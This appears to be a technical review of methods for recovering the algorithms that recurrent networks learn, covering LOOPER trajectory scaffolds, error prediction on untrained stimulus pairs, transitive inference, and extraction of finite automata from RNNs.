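D = 1 − (1 − d_x)(1 − d_v)

The difference in position, d_x, and the difference in direction, d_v, are each scaled to a maximum of 1. If both are 0.1, D is 0.19. If d_x is still 0.1 but the states are moving in very different directions, with d_v at 0.9, D is 0.91. LOOPER measures these differences relative to the local noise and chooses σ at each state from the distances to its nearest neighbours. The neighbours must be some minimum time apart, usually 10 steps, because otherwise most would be successive moments of the same trial.

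LOOPER first builds a matrix without direction and raises it to higher powers until more than 95 per cent of the entries in a row are non-zero. This links each neighbourhood to more distant ones. LOOPER then shifts the matrix by one time step to add the direction of travel.

### From transitions to trajectories

Each row of the transition matrix gives the probable destinations from one recorded state. LOOPER measures the similarity of two states by the correlation between their rows:

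S(x_i, x_j) = corr(row i, row j)

If the correlation is high, the system will probably do much the same thing next from either state, and the difference between them will soon disappear. LOOPER groups such states together, even if they are some distance apart.

Too many groups would merely reproduce the recording, while too few would combine states that lead to different places. LOOPER chooses the number that minimises the description length:

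MDL = I_loss + (k/2) log(n/2π)

The first term, I_loss, is the information lost by grouping. LOOPER calculates it from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original matrix and those of the grouped matrix. This divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution substitutes for another. LOOPER compares predictions several steps ahead because two states can have similar immediate futures but separate later. The second term penalises complexity. Here n is the number of recorded states and k is the number of entries in the grouped matrix, which is the square of the number of groups. With 1,000 recorded states, going from 20 groups to 21 adds 41 entries and raises the penalty by about 104. Since I_loss is n times a divergence, the extra group is worthwhile only if it lowers that divergence by more than about 0.1.

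LOOPER then looks for sequences of groups that the system repeats. For each group, it finds the most-travelled route that leads back to that group, called a loop. A trial in an experiment usually ends in a different state from the one it started in, so LOOPER adds an artificial state that comes after the end of every trial and before the start of every trial, making each trial a closed loop.

To compare two loops, LOOPER matches each group in one with the most similar group in the other and multiplies the similarities. Identical loops score 1, and ten-group loops whose best matches all have a similarity of 0.9 score 0.35. LOOPER combines similar loops into one trajectory and chooses the number of trajectories that best accounts for the recorded activity. If two loops share only part of their route, the model has one complete trajectory and a second that covers only the part where they differ.

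LOOPER finally divides each trajectory into bins, so that it can describe any moment with two numbers, one identifying the trajectory and the other giving the phase, or position along it. The average activity in a bin serves as the prediction for each recorded unit. A table lists the probabilities of moving from each bin to the others. Most bins have one likely successor, and the exceptions are mainly where trajectories split.

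*A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands* (Brennan and Proekt, 2019) had already used loop identity and phase to describe a roundworm's nervous system. The model predicted motor commands up to 30 seconds ahead, including in worms whose data had not been used to build it. This earlier method found loops from the eigenvectors of the transition matrix, which works for cycles that run at a single speed. LOOPER compares the sequences directly, so it can handle several speeds.

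### An example with three conditions

Suppose a network receives stimulus A, B or C, and we record one trial of each for three steps. At steps 1 and 2, the states for A, B and C are at positions 0, 3 and 6 along one axis. At step 3, they are at 1.3, 1.7 and 6. States from different steps are far apart along a second axis. For simplicity, we use ordinary distance for D, set σ to 1, and omit the adjustments for noise and direction.

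The next state observed after A at step 1 is at 0. The weights for the three destinations are exp(0) = 1 for A's state, exp(−4.5) = 0.011 for B's, and practically zero for C's. Dividing each weight by their total gives the first row of the table, and the other rows are calculated the same way.

| Present state | To A's next state | To B's next state | To C's next state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, step 1 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
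| B, step 1 | 0.011 | 0.978 | 0.011 |
| C, step 1 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| A, step 2 | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.000 |
| B, step 2 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.000 |
| C, step 2 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The full matrix has nine columns, one for each recorded state, but the six entries omitted from each row are practically zero. Across all nine columns, the rows for A and B have a correlation of −0.10 at step 1 and 0.996 at step 2. The states themselves are three units apart at both steps, but at step 2, unlike step 1, they are about to move to almost the same place.

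LOOPER would therefore keep A and B separate at step 1 and group them at step 2. If they stay together afterwards, A has one complete trajectory, B has a short branch that joins it, and C has its own trajectory. The scaffold, a plot of trajectory identity against time, would show three lines at step 1 and two from step 2 onward. This implies that the network's activity first differed for all three stimuli and then stopped distinguishing A from B.

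### Reading splits and merges

Brennan and colleagues studied a task in which a network receives two vibrations separated by a delay and must report whether the first had the higher frequency. They trained one network on pairs chosen so that the task could not be solved without using the first frequency. The network's scaffold begins as one trajectory, which splits into three when the first vibration arrives, one for each possible frequency of that vibration. These three stay separate during the delay, and each splits into two when the second vibration arrives, one branch for each answer. The six branches begin to merge after the response. Brennan and colleagues interpret these stages as classifying the first frequency, remembering it, comparing it with the second, and forgetting both.

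A complete merge supports a stronger conclusion than continued separation, because the hidden state is all that the network carries forward. If the trajectories stay apart, information about the difference is still present, but the network may not use it. To show that the network compares the two frequencies, one must also show that the same second frequency leads to different answers after different first frequencies.

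LOOPER's merges are approximate because it joins trajectories whose probable futures are similar enough, even if their states still differ somewhat. A merge is therefore a prediction, testable with new inputs, that the network will treat the two histories alike. In a network trained on the stimulus pairs from the original monkey experiment, two of the three trajectories merged during the delay, so Brennan and colleagues could look for specific errors on pairs it had not been trained on.

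The finished model can also take inputs. At each step, LOOPER multiplies the probability of each possible next bin by a factor that is larger when the current input is close to the average input recorded for that bin. To allow this, Brennan and Proekt included the network's inputs and outputs in the recorded state. Inputs are brief, so a simulated state may reach the relevant split too early or too late. If no allowed transition matches the input, the simulation goes back to an earlier state with a matching transition. In their simulations of a trained network, it went back on 5 per cent of steps, by an average of 3.7 steps.

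### How well the models reproduce activity

The LOOPER model reconstructed the recorded activity of a noisy network of 100 LSTM units with an R² of 0.99, and that of neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex with an R² of 0.97. Reconstruction is a fairly easy test because the model contains averages of the same data, so Brennan and colleagues also started the model from states in held-out trials and compared its forecasts with the activity that followed. The median correlation was 0.98 for the trained network over 40 time steps, 0.95 for the monkey neurons over 19, 0.79 for electrodes in mouse cortex over 50, and 0.62 for human brain scans over 20. They chose periods without task-relevant stimuli, so the model did not have to predict the effect of an input.

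The animal and human figures are for averages over several trials, which are less noisy than single trials. On single monkey trials, the mean correlation was 0.775. The monkey data also come from many separate sessions with only one to seven neurons in each, so Brennan and Proekt combined neurons from trials with the same stimuli into artificial trials. They didn't give LOOPER the stimulus labels, but they acknowledge that combining neurons this way introduced information about the stimuli. The network recordings avoid this problem because all the units come from the same trial. As a further control, LOOPER found no trajectories in an untrained network.

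Accurate forecasts don't establish that the scaffold is right. Brennan and colleagues compared LOOPER with conventional hidden Markov models, which they fitted by searching for the states and transition probabilities that made the recorded data most likely. The two methods reproduced activity about equally well, but LOOPER was much better at identifying the task condition from the model's current state. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ in how clearly they show what the system holds in memory. Part of the difference may come from the number of states, since for the trained network the hidden Markov model had 66 states and the LOOPER model had 300 bins.

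### Settings and assumptions

The most important setting is the number of nearest neighbours used to estimate the size of each neighbourhood. Brennan and colleagues recommend setting it close to the number of times each condition occurs in the recording. With ten trials per condition, they used seven neighbours for both the monkey and the original network. When Brennan and Proekt varied the number in the monkey data, using too few neighbours left repeated trials of the same condition in separate trajectories, while using too many merged all the trajectories. The description-length penalty can't correct a poor choice, because LOOPER applies it to a transition matrix that already depends on the neighbourhoods chosen.

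Other settings had little effect on reconstruction accuracy, but they can change the scaffold. In one test, Brennan and Proekt increased the neighbourhood size and reduced how much similarities spread through the matrix. The resulting scaffold had very different timings, and after the second vibration its trajectories split by which button the monkey pressed rather than by stimulus pair. For noisy human brain scans, Brennan and colleagues ran the method over a range of settings and reported how often the trajectories were separate at each moment. The same check would be sensible whenever an argument about a network's algorithm depends on trajectories merging.

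LOOPER also assumes that the rule governing the dynamics stays the same throughout the recording, so the system must not be learning. A trained network with fixed weights satisfies this assumption exactly, and short recording sessions can approximate it in animals. The recording must also contain enough information to reconstruct the relevant variables. If it doesn't, states that evolve differently will look the same, and LOOPER's output may show a merge that never happened.

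LOOPER can work on chaotic systems. It reconstructed a noisy version of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, with a mean correlation of 0.96. Brennan and colleagues are less sure that it suits open-ended tasks in which the system continually interacts with its surroundings. In navigation, for example, an animal's location can vary continuously in two dimensions, and a few separate trajectories may poorly describe how its brain represents that location. They suggest that a method that recovers the whole surface of states may be more informative for such tasks.

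## Can the recovered structure predict errors on untrained stimulus combinations?

If a merge in LOOPER's scaffold is real, the network should fail when the right answer depends on the difference that the network no longer acts on. Brennan and colleagues tested this on the frequency-comparison task, using the network they had trained on the stimulus pairs from the original monkey experiment. They used the merge to predict which new frequency pairs the network would get right and which it would get wrong, then compared these predictions with its answers.

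### The task and its flaw

In the original experiment, a monkey feels a vibration of frequency F1 on its fingertip and, after a three-second delay, another of frequency F2. It then presses one of two buttons to report which was higher. The network receives each vibration as a number for ten time steps. It has 100 LSTM units and can output "greater" (F2 is higher than F1), "less" or "no output". It must give no output until F2 has ended and then answer during a short window.

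Brennan and Proekt added noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 to the input at every step. They also added noise to the hidden and cell state of every unit, at about 4 per cent of the normal variation in those values. They trained the network until its loss fell below 0.01, and counted its most frequent output during the window as its answer for each trial.

To match the monkey recordings, they used three values of F1, each with one lower and one higher F2:

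| F1 | F2 | Correct answer |
|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | below 10 | less |
| 10 | 15 | greater |
| 20 | 15 | less |
| 20 | 25 | greater |
| 40 | 30 | less |
| 40 | 50 | greater |

The flaw is that only one value of F2, 15, follows two different values of F1. Every other F2 has a single right answer throughout training, such as "greater" for 25 and "less" for 30. A network can memorise those answers and use F1 only to tell 10 from 20 when F2 is 15.

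### What a merge implies

If two values of F1 lead to the same hidden state before F2 arrives, the network must respond identically to any given F2 after either value. This rules out merging 10 with 20, because an F2 of 15 requires "greater" after one and "less" after the other. But 40 shares no F2 with either of them in the training set, so the network can get a perfect training score whether it keeps all three values apart, merges 40 with 20, or merges 40 with 10.

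In the network that Brennan and colleagues analysed, the trajectories for 20 and 40 merged during the delay, while the trajectory for 10 stayed separate. After 20 or 40, the answer can therefore depend only on F2. To match the training pairs, it must be "less" for 15, "greater" for 25, "less" for 30 and "greater" for 50. These answers alternate as F2 rises, so the network can't be comparing F2 with a single value between 20 and 40, and has in effect learned a lookup table.

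Four untrained pairs combine 20 or 40 with an F2 that the network met in training only after the other:

| Untrained pair (F1, F2) | Training pair with the same F2 | Predicted answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 25) | (20, 25) | greater | less |
| (20, 30) | (40, 30) | less | greater |
| (40, 15) | (20, 15) | less | less |
| (20, 50) | (40, 50) | greater | greater |

The network should fail on the first two pairs and succeed on the others, even though it has equal experience with all of them. The merge gives no basis for predicting performance on the remaining five untrained combinations, such as (10, 30), because in each of them F2 follows a remembered state that it never followed during training.

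### The observed errors

The network answered as predicted on 99 per cent of trials. Brennan and Proekt also ran the LOOPER model on the new pairs, and it gave the wrong answers on 100 per cent of trials. This simulation checks the derivation by hand by showing that the errors follow from the recovered transitions, without anyone interpreting the scaffold.

If noise had blurred the memory of F1, the network's answers to (40, 25) would have varied from trial to trial, but they were consistently wrong. The input noise is also much too small to make the network confuse 20 with 40. Averaged over ten steps, its standard deviation is about 0.5, while the two stimuli differ by 20. A general weakness on unfamiliar pairs cannot explain the result either, because the network answered (40, 15) and (20, 50) correctly.

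The errors are weaker evidence about when the network lost the distinction. A network that stored F1 throughout the delay but stopped distinguishing 20 from 40 once F2 arrived would give the same four answers. The conclusion about when the merge happened depends on LOOPER's analysis of the activity.

In some training runs, Brennan and colleagues found a scaffold that merged 10 with 40 instead. They report that these networks also scored almost perfectly in training, but don't report testing them on new pairs. By the same reasoning, an F2 of 15 after 10 or 40 should produce "greater", as it does for the training pair (10, 15). These networks should therefore fail on (40, 15), which the other network got right, so testing this pair would be a simple way to tell the two merges apart. These networks should also wrongly answer "less" to (10, 30) and succeed on (10, 50). The reasoning doesn't predict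 their answer to (40, 25), because 25 occurred in training only after 20.

### The repaired training set

The control was the network whose scaffold kept all three values of F1 separate during the delay. Brennan and colleagues had trained it on a repaired set of six pairs, in which each F1 shared an F2 with at least one other F1. It answered all the new pairs correctly. The LSTM design can therefore learn the comparison, and the other network probably failed to learn it because of the original training pairs.

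The repair makes the shortcut harder but can't exclude every merge. Training forces a network to keep two values of F1 apart only if both are paired with the same F2 and that F2 lies between them. Suppose the pairs are (10, below 10), (10, 15), (20, 15), (20, 30), (40, 30) and (40, 50). The network must separate 10 from 20 because both are paired with 15, and 20 from 40 because both are paired with 30. But 10 and 40 have no F2 in common, so a network could still merge them and answer all six pairs correctly.

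No other choice of six pairs avoids this if each F1 has just one lower and one higher F2. To separate the middle F1 from its neighbours, the lowest F1 must have a higher partner that lies below the middle value, and the highest F1 must have a lower partner that lies above it. Separating the lowest F1 from the highest would also require those two partners to be the same frequency, which is impossible. A seventh pair, such as (40, 15) in the example, would force the network to keep 10 and 40 apart as well. The control network learned to keep all three values apart even though its training pairs didn't require it.

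### A difference that the network does not use

Demixed principal component analysis (demixed PCA) finds directions in state space along which activity varies with one labelled feature of the task, such as F1. Brennan and Proekt applied it to the network that had merged 20 and 40. At each time step, they used a Kruskal–Wallis test to compare activity on trials with the two values. The activity still differed significantly when F2 arrived (p < 0.01).

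Someone who concluded from this that the network remembered F1 would have predicted correct answers on all four new pairs, but the network got two wrong. The test shows only that the two sets of states differ along the chosen direction. Demixed PCA uses the F1 labels to choose that direction in a 200-dimensional space, so it can find a small leftover difference that doesn't affect the answer.

Suppose the states after 20 and 40 differ by 0.5 along one axis, with noise of 0.1, while the network's response to F2 depends only on its position along another axis. An analyst could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, but the network would give the same answers for both. Similarly, in the context-dependent network of Mante and colleagues, irrelevant evidence visibly moved the state but had little lasting effect.

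LOOPER doesn't use the labels. It merged the trajectories for 20 and 40 because the remaining difference between them had too little effect on the states' probable futures. The threshold for merging depends on the neighbourhood size, so LOOPER could also merge states whose difference does matter. Here, the answers to new pairs show that the merge was correct.

### How much one network can establish

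The 99 per cent figure is a share of trials, all from one network with one set of weights. The trials show that this network errs consistently, but not how often LOOPER would find the right merge in other networks. If each of the four new pairs had two equally likely outcomes, a guess would have matched all four one time in 16. A stronger test would be to train many networks, predict each one's errors from its scaffold, and count the correct predictions. Networks that merged 10 with 40 would be especially informative, because LOOPER would have to predict a different set of errors for them.

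Brennan and Proekt also used different analysis settings for the two networks. For the network with the flawed training set, they smoothed the activity more and used five delays instead of ten. Delays can hide a merge for a while, so using fewer would tend to reveal it sooner. The 2023 paper lists the same two combinations of settings, but assigns them the other way round if its label "modified" refers to the repaired training set. Either way, some of the difference between the two scaffolds could come from the analysis. The networks' answers to new pairs, which don't depend on these settings, confirm that the networks differ, but the comparison of scaffolds would be more convincing if both were produced with the same settings.

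For a task this small, the scaffold is arguably unnecessary for predicting errors, because it would be easy to test the network on all nine untrained combinations. Much of the prediction also comes from the training set alone, which narrows the possibilities to three. The dynamics then show which of the three the network learned.

Predicting errors from the recovered structure becomes more useful as the number of combinations grows. With ten stimuli and sequences of six, there are a million possible inputs, and an experimenter who knew which histories a network merges would know where to look for failures. In an animal, every test also takes time, and the animal may learn from it if it receives a reward.

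### Putting a list in order

In *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (2024), Kay, Biderman and colleagues studied untrained combinations in many more networks. Transitive inference means concluding that A ranks above C after learning that A ranks above B and B above C. Their task has seven ranked items, A to G, each represented by 100 random numbers unrelated to its rank. A recurrent network with 100 units receives one item, then another after a delay, and must choose the higher-ranking one. They trained the networks only on neighbouring items, such as A and B. Each pair can appear in either order, so there are 12 types of training trial, which leaves 30 for testing.

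The reasoning about merges shows that the training trials require little memory. In training, B comes second only after A or C, and the correct choice depends on which came first, so the network must distinguish A from C in memory. For the same reason, it must distinguish B from D, C from E, D from F, and E from G. Two remembered states are enough, one shared by A, B, E and F and the other by C, D and G.

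A network with only these two states could answer all 12 training types correctly. But it would wrongly choose D when shown A and then D, because A shares a state with E, and D is the right choice after E. It would get 13 of the 30 test types right and 12 wrong, and the training trials wouldn't determine its answers to the other five. Answering all 30 test types correctly takes at least four remembered states, because only neighbours can share a state. This calculation concerns the training set, not any particular network in the study.

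Kay and colleagues trained 200 networks in each of ten variants, which differed in their initial weights, in which weights training could change, and in the penalties on large weights and high activity. All 2,000 networks answered the training trials correctly, but only 1,673 also answered every test trial correctly. That number ranged from 65 in one variant to all 200 in some others. These counts may be somewhat high because the test trials influenced when training ended, although they never directly changed the weights. Training stopped once a network answered every trial type correctly, including the test types, or once its task error fell below a threshold.

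In one group of successful networks, all the weights were trainable, the initial recurrent weights were small, and training penalised large weights and high activity. In these networks, Kay and colleagues found a simple method they call subtraction. Each item pushes the state along a line by an amount that depends on its rank. During the delay, the state rotates half a turn, which reverses the sign of the first item's contribution. The second item then adds its own push along the same line.

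Suppose A contributes 3, B contributes 2, and so on down to −3 for G. If B comes first, the state moves to 2 and rotates to −2 during the delay. D then adds 0, leaving −2, and a negative total means that the first item ranks higher. In the opposite order, D leaves the state at 0 and B raises it to 2, so the network chooses the second item. In general, the total is

r₂ − r₁

where r₁ and r₂ are the contributions of the two items. Its sign is right for every pair, whether or not the pair occurred in training.

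To check that the rotation is sufficient, Kay and colleagues took a linear approximation at a fixed point near the start of the trajectories. They kept only its half-turn oscillation and gave it the same sequence of inputs. In the resulting plane, a straight line could separate trials where the first item was correct from trials where the second was correct.

The method also predicts that the network should answer faster and more reliably when the items are further apart, because neighbours give a total of 1 or −1, while A and G give 6 or −6. All the networks that generalised showed this pattern, which psychologists have long observed in people and animals. If a network instead worked through the list one link at a time, distant pairs would take more steps. Subtraction fits the "geometric" strategy described in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026), which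 puts the items in order beforehand so that each question needs a single comparison however far apart they are.

The order of the items gives a more specific prediction. If the first item's contribution shrinks to 80 per cent during the delay, A followed by D gives a total of −2.4, while D followed by A gives 3. The network should then answer faster when A comes second. If the contribution grows during the delay, it should answer faster when A comes first. Kay and colleagues found that the relative strength of the two items in the network's activity predicted which order was faster. In the subtracting networks, the first item's contribution shrank, so they were faster when the end item, A or G, came second. Of the 292 people whose answers they analysed on the same task, 189 showed the opposite pattern, which is evidence against this version of subtraction as a model of how people do the task.

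These analyses explain correct answers on untrained pairs, whereas Brennan and colleagues predicted incorrect ones. Kay and colleagues analysed only the networks that generalised. The 327 networks that failed would allow a much larger test of whether dynamics can predict specific errors, if the analyst made the predictions before looking at the answers.

Work on transformers, which don't carry a single hidden state from step to step, suggests that failures of this kind can also be visible in a network's activity. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained small transformers only on pairs of neighbouring items. As the transformers began to answer distant pairs correctly, their internal representations of the items collapsed onto a line in rank order.

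*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes transformers that had to learn the order of a list from examples in their input. Those trained only on neighbouring pairs failed to make transitive inferences. They did better than chance on some pairs containing A or G, but this requires only remembering that A always ranks higher and G always ranks lower. The direction that accounted for the most variation in their activity, about 73 per cent, separated the trained pairs by their correct answer. Neither that direction nor the one that accounted for the next most variation distinguished between untrained pairs in the middle of the list, such as F with D and D with F, which require opposite answers.

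## Can an exact algorithm be extracted when the inputs are symbols?

LOOPER works from noisy recordings, so its merges are approximate. An analyst can be stricter with a noiseless network that reads symbols from a small alphabet. Each hidden state leads to one next state per symbol, which the analyst can compute from the network's equations. The analyst can therefore try to rewrite the network as a finite automaton, whose complete rule fits in a table.

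### From hidden states to an automaton

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) use a simple method to extract an automaton from a recurrent network. They run the network on every sequence in a chosen set and treat the hidden state after each sequence as a state of the automaton, merging hidden states that are less than a small distance ε apart. If reading a 1 moves the network from state A to state B, the automaton gets a transition from A to B labelled 1. The network's readout gives the output for each state.

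The resulting automaton usually has more states than it needs. Two states are equivalent if every further sequence of symbols, including the empty one, leads to the same output from both. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method from 1971, finds equivalent states without testing all of the infinitely many sequences. It first groups the states by output. It then splits any group in which the same symbol takes members to different groups, and repeats this until no group splits. Merging each remaining group into one state gives the smallest automaton with the same behaviour.

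In the parity task, a network reads 0s and 1s and must output 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an analyst extracts these four states:

| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A (start) | 0 | A | B |
| B | 1 | B | C |
| C | 0 | C | D |
| D | 1 | D | C |

Grouping by output puts A with C and B with D. Reading a 0 changes nothing. Reading a 1 takes A to B and C to D, which are in the same group, and takes both B and D to C. Neither group splits, so two states suffice, one for an odd count of 1s and one for an even count.

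If one entry changes so that D stays at D after a 1, the machine still answers correctly until the fourth 1, but all four states now behave differently. For example, A and C both output 0, but after two more 1s the machine outputs 0 if it started from A and 1 if it started from C.

### Clustering and counterexamples

Early extraction methods divided the network's state space into regions and treated each region as one state of the extracted automaton. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) traces the clustering of hidden states to work by Giles and colleagues in 1991 and 1992. Omlin and Giles (1996) instead divided each unit's range into equal intervals. With only two intervals per unit, a network of 50 units has 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵. Both approaches fix the regions before extraction, so if a region contains hidden states that behave differently,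 the procedure does not correct it.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the network's answers to decide where to divide the space. They applied L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of query to a teacher. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the language, which the trained network can answer directly. The second presents a complete automaton and requests a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

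To look for counterexamples, Weiss and colleagues built another automaton from regions of the network's state space, starting with a single region. When this automaton and the L* proposal classified a string differently, they ran the string through the network. If the proposal was wrong, L* received the string as a counterexample and added states. If the region-based automaton was wrong, the method split a region that had combined states with different futures. Each state in the final L* automaton therefore exists because the network treats particular strings differently.

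The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a benchmark set of small languages. In 36 of 54 further tests on networks trained on randomly generated languages, its result matched the target language exactly. Splitting each unit's range in two instead often produced more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

The search for counterexamples also exposed errors that ordinary tests had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Their method soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The invalid strings in the training and test sets were mostly altered versions of valid addresses, so strings this short were probably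 rare in both.

The method never found a good automaton for the email network. After 178 seconds it proposed one with 134 states, which agreed with the network on the training strings about as often as chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. A failed extraction can still reveal specific errors, as the merged trajectories did for untrained vibration pairs.

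### How states merge during training

To see how an exact algorithm can develop, van Rossem and Saxe trained a network of 100 units on the parity of all binary sequences up to length 10. After each pass through the training data, they extracted an automaton, treating two hidden states as the same if the distance between them was below 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the hidden states.

At first, the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training sequence. This tree is a lookup table, so there is no reason to expect it to give a correct answer at length 11. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. The error on longer sequences then fell suddenly and simultaneously at all tested lengths, and the trained network was accurate on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

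Van Rossem and Saxe propose that hidden states merge because of continuity, even though the training objective doesn't reward merging directly. Nearby hidden states have similar outputs. Suppose two sequences require the same output, and the network already produces it for one of them. Moving the other sequence's hidden state closer to the first's also moves its output closer to the target, so gradient descent can reduce the error by bringing the two states together.

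Their simplified model of two nearby states predicts a merge only if the states require the same output after every continuation in the training set, and if

C < N · G^(n−m)

N is the number of these continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two original sequences. G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network multiplies the distance between states, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network. Because G is below 1, merging is easier for longer sequences. In the experiment, all 103,460 merged pairs required the same outputs after every continuation.

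Merging states lets the network handle longer sequences. If a particular ten-symbol sequence leads to the same state as the three-symbol sequence 101, an eleventh symbol takes the network to a state it also reaches after four symbols, where it has already learned the correct output. Once every transition leads to an existing state, even a sequence of a million symbols only revisits states that the network learned during training.

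Some equivalent states never merged, especially those reached by short sequences, but their transitions still led to correct outputs. Hopcroft's algorithm reduced the final automaton to the two-state parity machine.

Two automata with a and b states are certain to agree everywhere if they agree on all sequences up to length a + b − 2. Van Rossem and Saxe say that a finite learned automaton must match the task if training includes all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states in the task automaton, which isn't quite enough because it ignores the size of the learned automaton. The altered four-state machine above is correct on every sequence up to length 3, which is longer than their condition requires for parity and long enough to visit all four of the machine's states, but it fails on 1111. For parity, training up to length 10 guarantees a correct result only if the learned automaton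 has at most ten states. For larger ones, one has to check the transitions, as the reduction by Hopcroft's algorithm does.

If merging stops partway, some transitions still lead to states that no training sequence reached. The network should then process a long sequence correctly as long as it stays in states reached in training, and become unreliable once it leaves them. It could therefore succeed on one sequence and fail on another of the same length, and the extracted transitions would show where to expect errors.

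Suppose each symbol beyond the tenth has a 5 per cent chance of permanently taking the network out of the trained states, after which it guesses. At length 20, about 60 per cent of sequences would still be on a trained path, giving an accuracy of about 80 per cent. At length 100, only 1 per cent would be, and accuracy would be close to chance. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the initial weights, accuracy at length 100 jumped from 50 to 100 per cent. Sequences of 11 to 20 symbols would be a better test for partial merging than sequences of 100.

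### Training networks to yield transducers

A finite-state transducer is an automaton that also writes output as it reads. Ginn and colleagues trained networks in order to extract transducers for real language data. Their tasks were inflection (such as turning "run" plus grammatical tags into "runs"), converting spelling to pronunciation, and replacing historical spellings with standard ones.

They first aligned the letters of each input with those of its output, then trained a small vanilla network to predict the output for each input symbol. A penalty on large weight matrices encouraged the hidden states to settle near fixed points. After training, they clustered the hidden states and used the most common transitions between clusters. If the same symbol led from one cluster to several clusters, a classifier split the starting cluster.

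The table gives the average percentage of held-out words that each kind of transducer got exactly right. OSTIA is a classical algorithm that builds a tree from the training examples and merges states whenever no example contradicts the merge.

| Task | Languages | Extracted from networks | OSTIA | Written by linguistics students |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inflection | 22 | 76% | 16% | 90% |
| Spelling to pronunciation | 15 | 33% | 6% | not tested |
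| Historical spelling | 7 | 51% | 44% | not tested |

Some OSTIA runs stopped early at a one-day limit, but its low scores still show that it is risky to merge two states just because the data contain no counterexample. The distances between the networks' hidden states provided extra evidence about which states to merge.

For inflection, accuracy ranged from 38 per cent in Tagalog to 99 per cent in Chewa. Pronunciation was harder partly because it can depend on letters the network hasn't read yet. The "c" sounds different in "cat" and "cent", but a network reading from left to right has to output a sound before it reads the next letter.

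These figures measure whether the transducers give the right words, not whether they match the networks they were extracted from. In Cebuano, the extracted and handwritten transducers both scored 86.5 per cent, but the extracted one had 280 states and the handwritten one had 30. Ginn and colleagues had already merged equivalent states, so the extra states must either distinguish input histories that the handwritten rules treat alike or output the same letters at different times.

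### How exact is the result?

In one sense, an exact automaton always exists, because a network with finite numerical precision is itself a finite automaton. But that automaton can be far too large to write down. A network with 100 hidden values of 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰⁰ possible states. In practice, researchers want to know whether a particular small automaton matches a particular network. For idealised networks with unlimited precision, *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a network matches a given probabilistic automaton.

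The answer can depend on how finely one divides the state space. Kolen (1993) warned in *Fool's Gold* that coarse measurements and sensitivity to starting conditions can make extraction produce a finite automaton that the network doesn't implement. Suppose a hidden state moves around a circle by 0.1001 of a turn at each step, and an analyst divides the circle into ten equal parts. Starting from the middle of one part, the state advances exactly one part per step for 499 steps, like a machine that repeatedly counts to ten. But it skips a part at step 500, and its full cycle has 10,000 positions.

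Extraction can also produce the automaton for the intended language when the network hasn't learned that language exactly. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among letters, and it classified every training and test string correctly. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for that language. The search took another 85 seconds to find that the network wrongly accepted "aca11". An analyst who had stopped after a minute would have concluded that the network had learned the language exactly. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), Merrill and Tsilivis also benefited from using more data during extraction, and they recovered faithful automata for all the Tomita languages.

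An automaton that is correct for short sequences can fail on long ones if the network doesn't keep its states apart. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, studied this in networks that must track which of a finite set of states they are in. Suppose a network represents even parity as 1 and odd parity as −1, and reading a 1 changes h to −h. An error of 0.1 changes sign at each step but never shrinks. With the rule h → −tanh(2h), the state alternates between about 0.96 and −0.96, and each step reduces a small error to about a sixth of its size.

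Chung and colleagues proved that the same problem affects every affine network, one in which each symbol changes the hidden state by a linear map plus a constant. If such a network represents the automaton's states exactly, it can't correct errors along the directions that separate them. They measured the risk of confusing two states by dividing the average distance of hidden states from the centre of their own group by the smallest distance between two centres. When this ratio is below ½, a hidden state at the average distance is still closer to its own group's centre than to any other.

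The networks were trained on sequences up to length 60 and tested up to length 1,000. The two designs that could correct errors, including an ordinary tanh network, passed at length 1,000 on all three main tasks. Most affine networks failed at shorter lengths on at least one of these tasks. On a task that required tracking the order of three objects, the step at which the ratio reached ½ predicted how long affine networks stayed accurate (a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales). Parity was a weaker test. Several affine networks passed it at length 1,000, which they can do without correcting errors as long as the errors stay too small to change the answer.

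A network that fails may still contain an exact automaton. In *The Automaton Underneath*, Howe (2026) trained networks that apply input-dependent reflections to the hidden state, then add an input-dependent vector. On parity, they were perfect at the training length of 32 but at chance by position 512. When Howe removed the added vector, without retraining, all five networks generalised to position 512, with a median accuracy of 100 per cent. The reflections had learned parity, but the added vector caused a drift that hid it. An automaton extracted from short sequences would therefore describe the reflections correctly but wrongly imply that the complete network works at any length. The repair was less reliable in networks with more reflections than parity needs, where it worked in only one or two of five.

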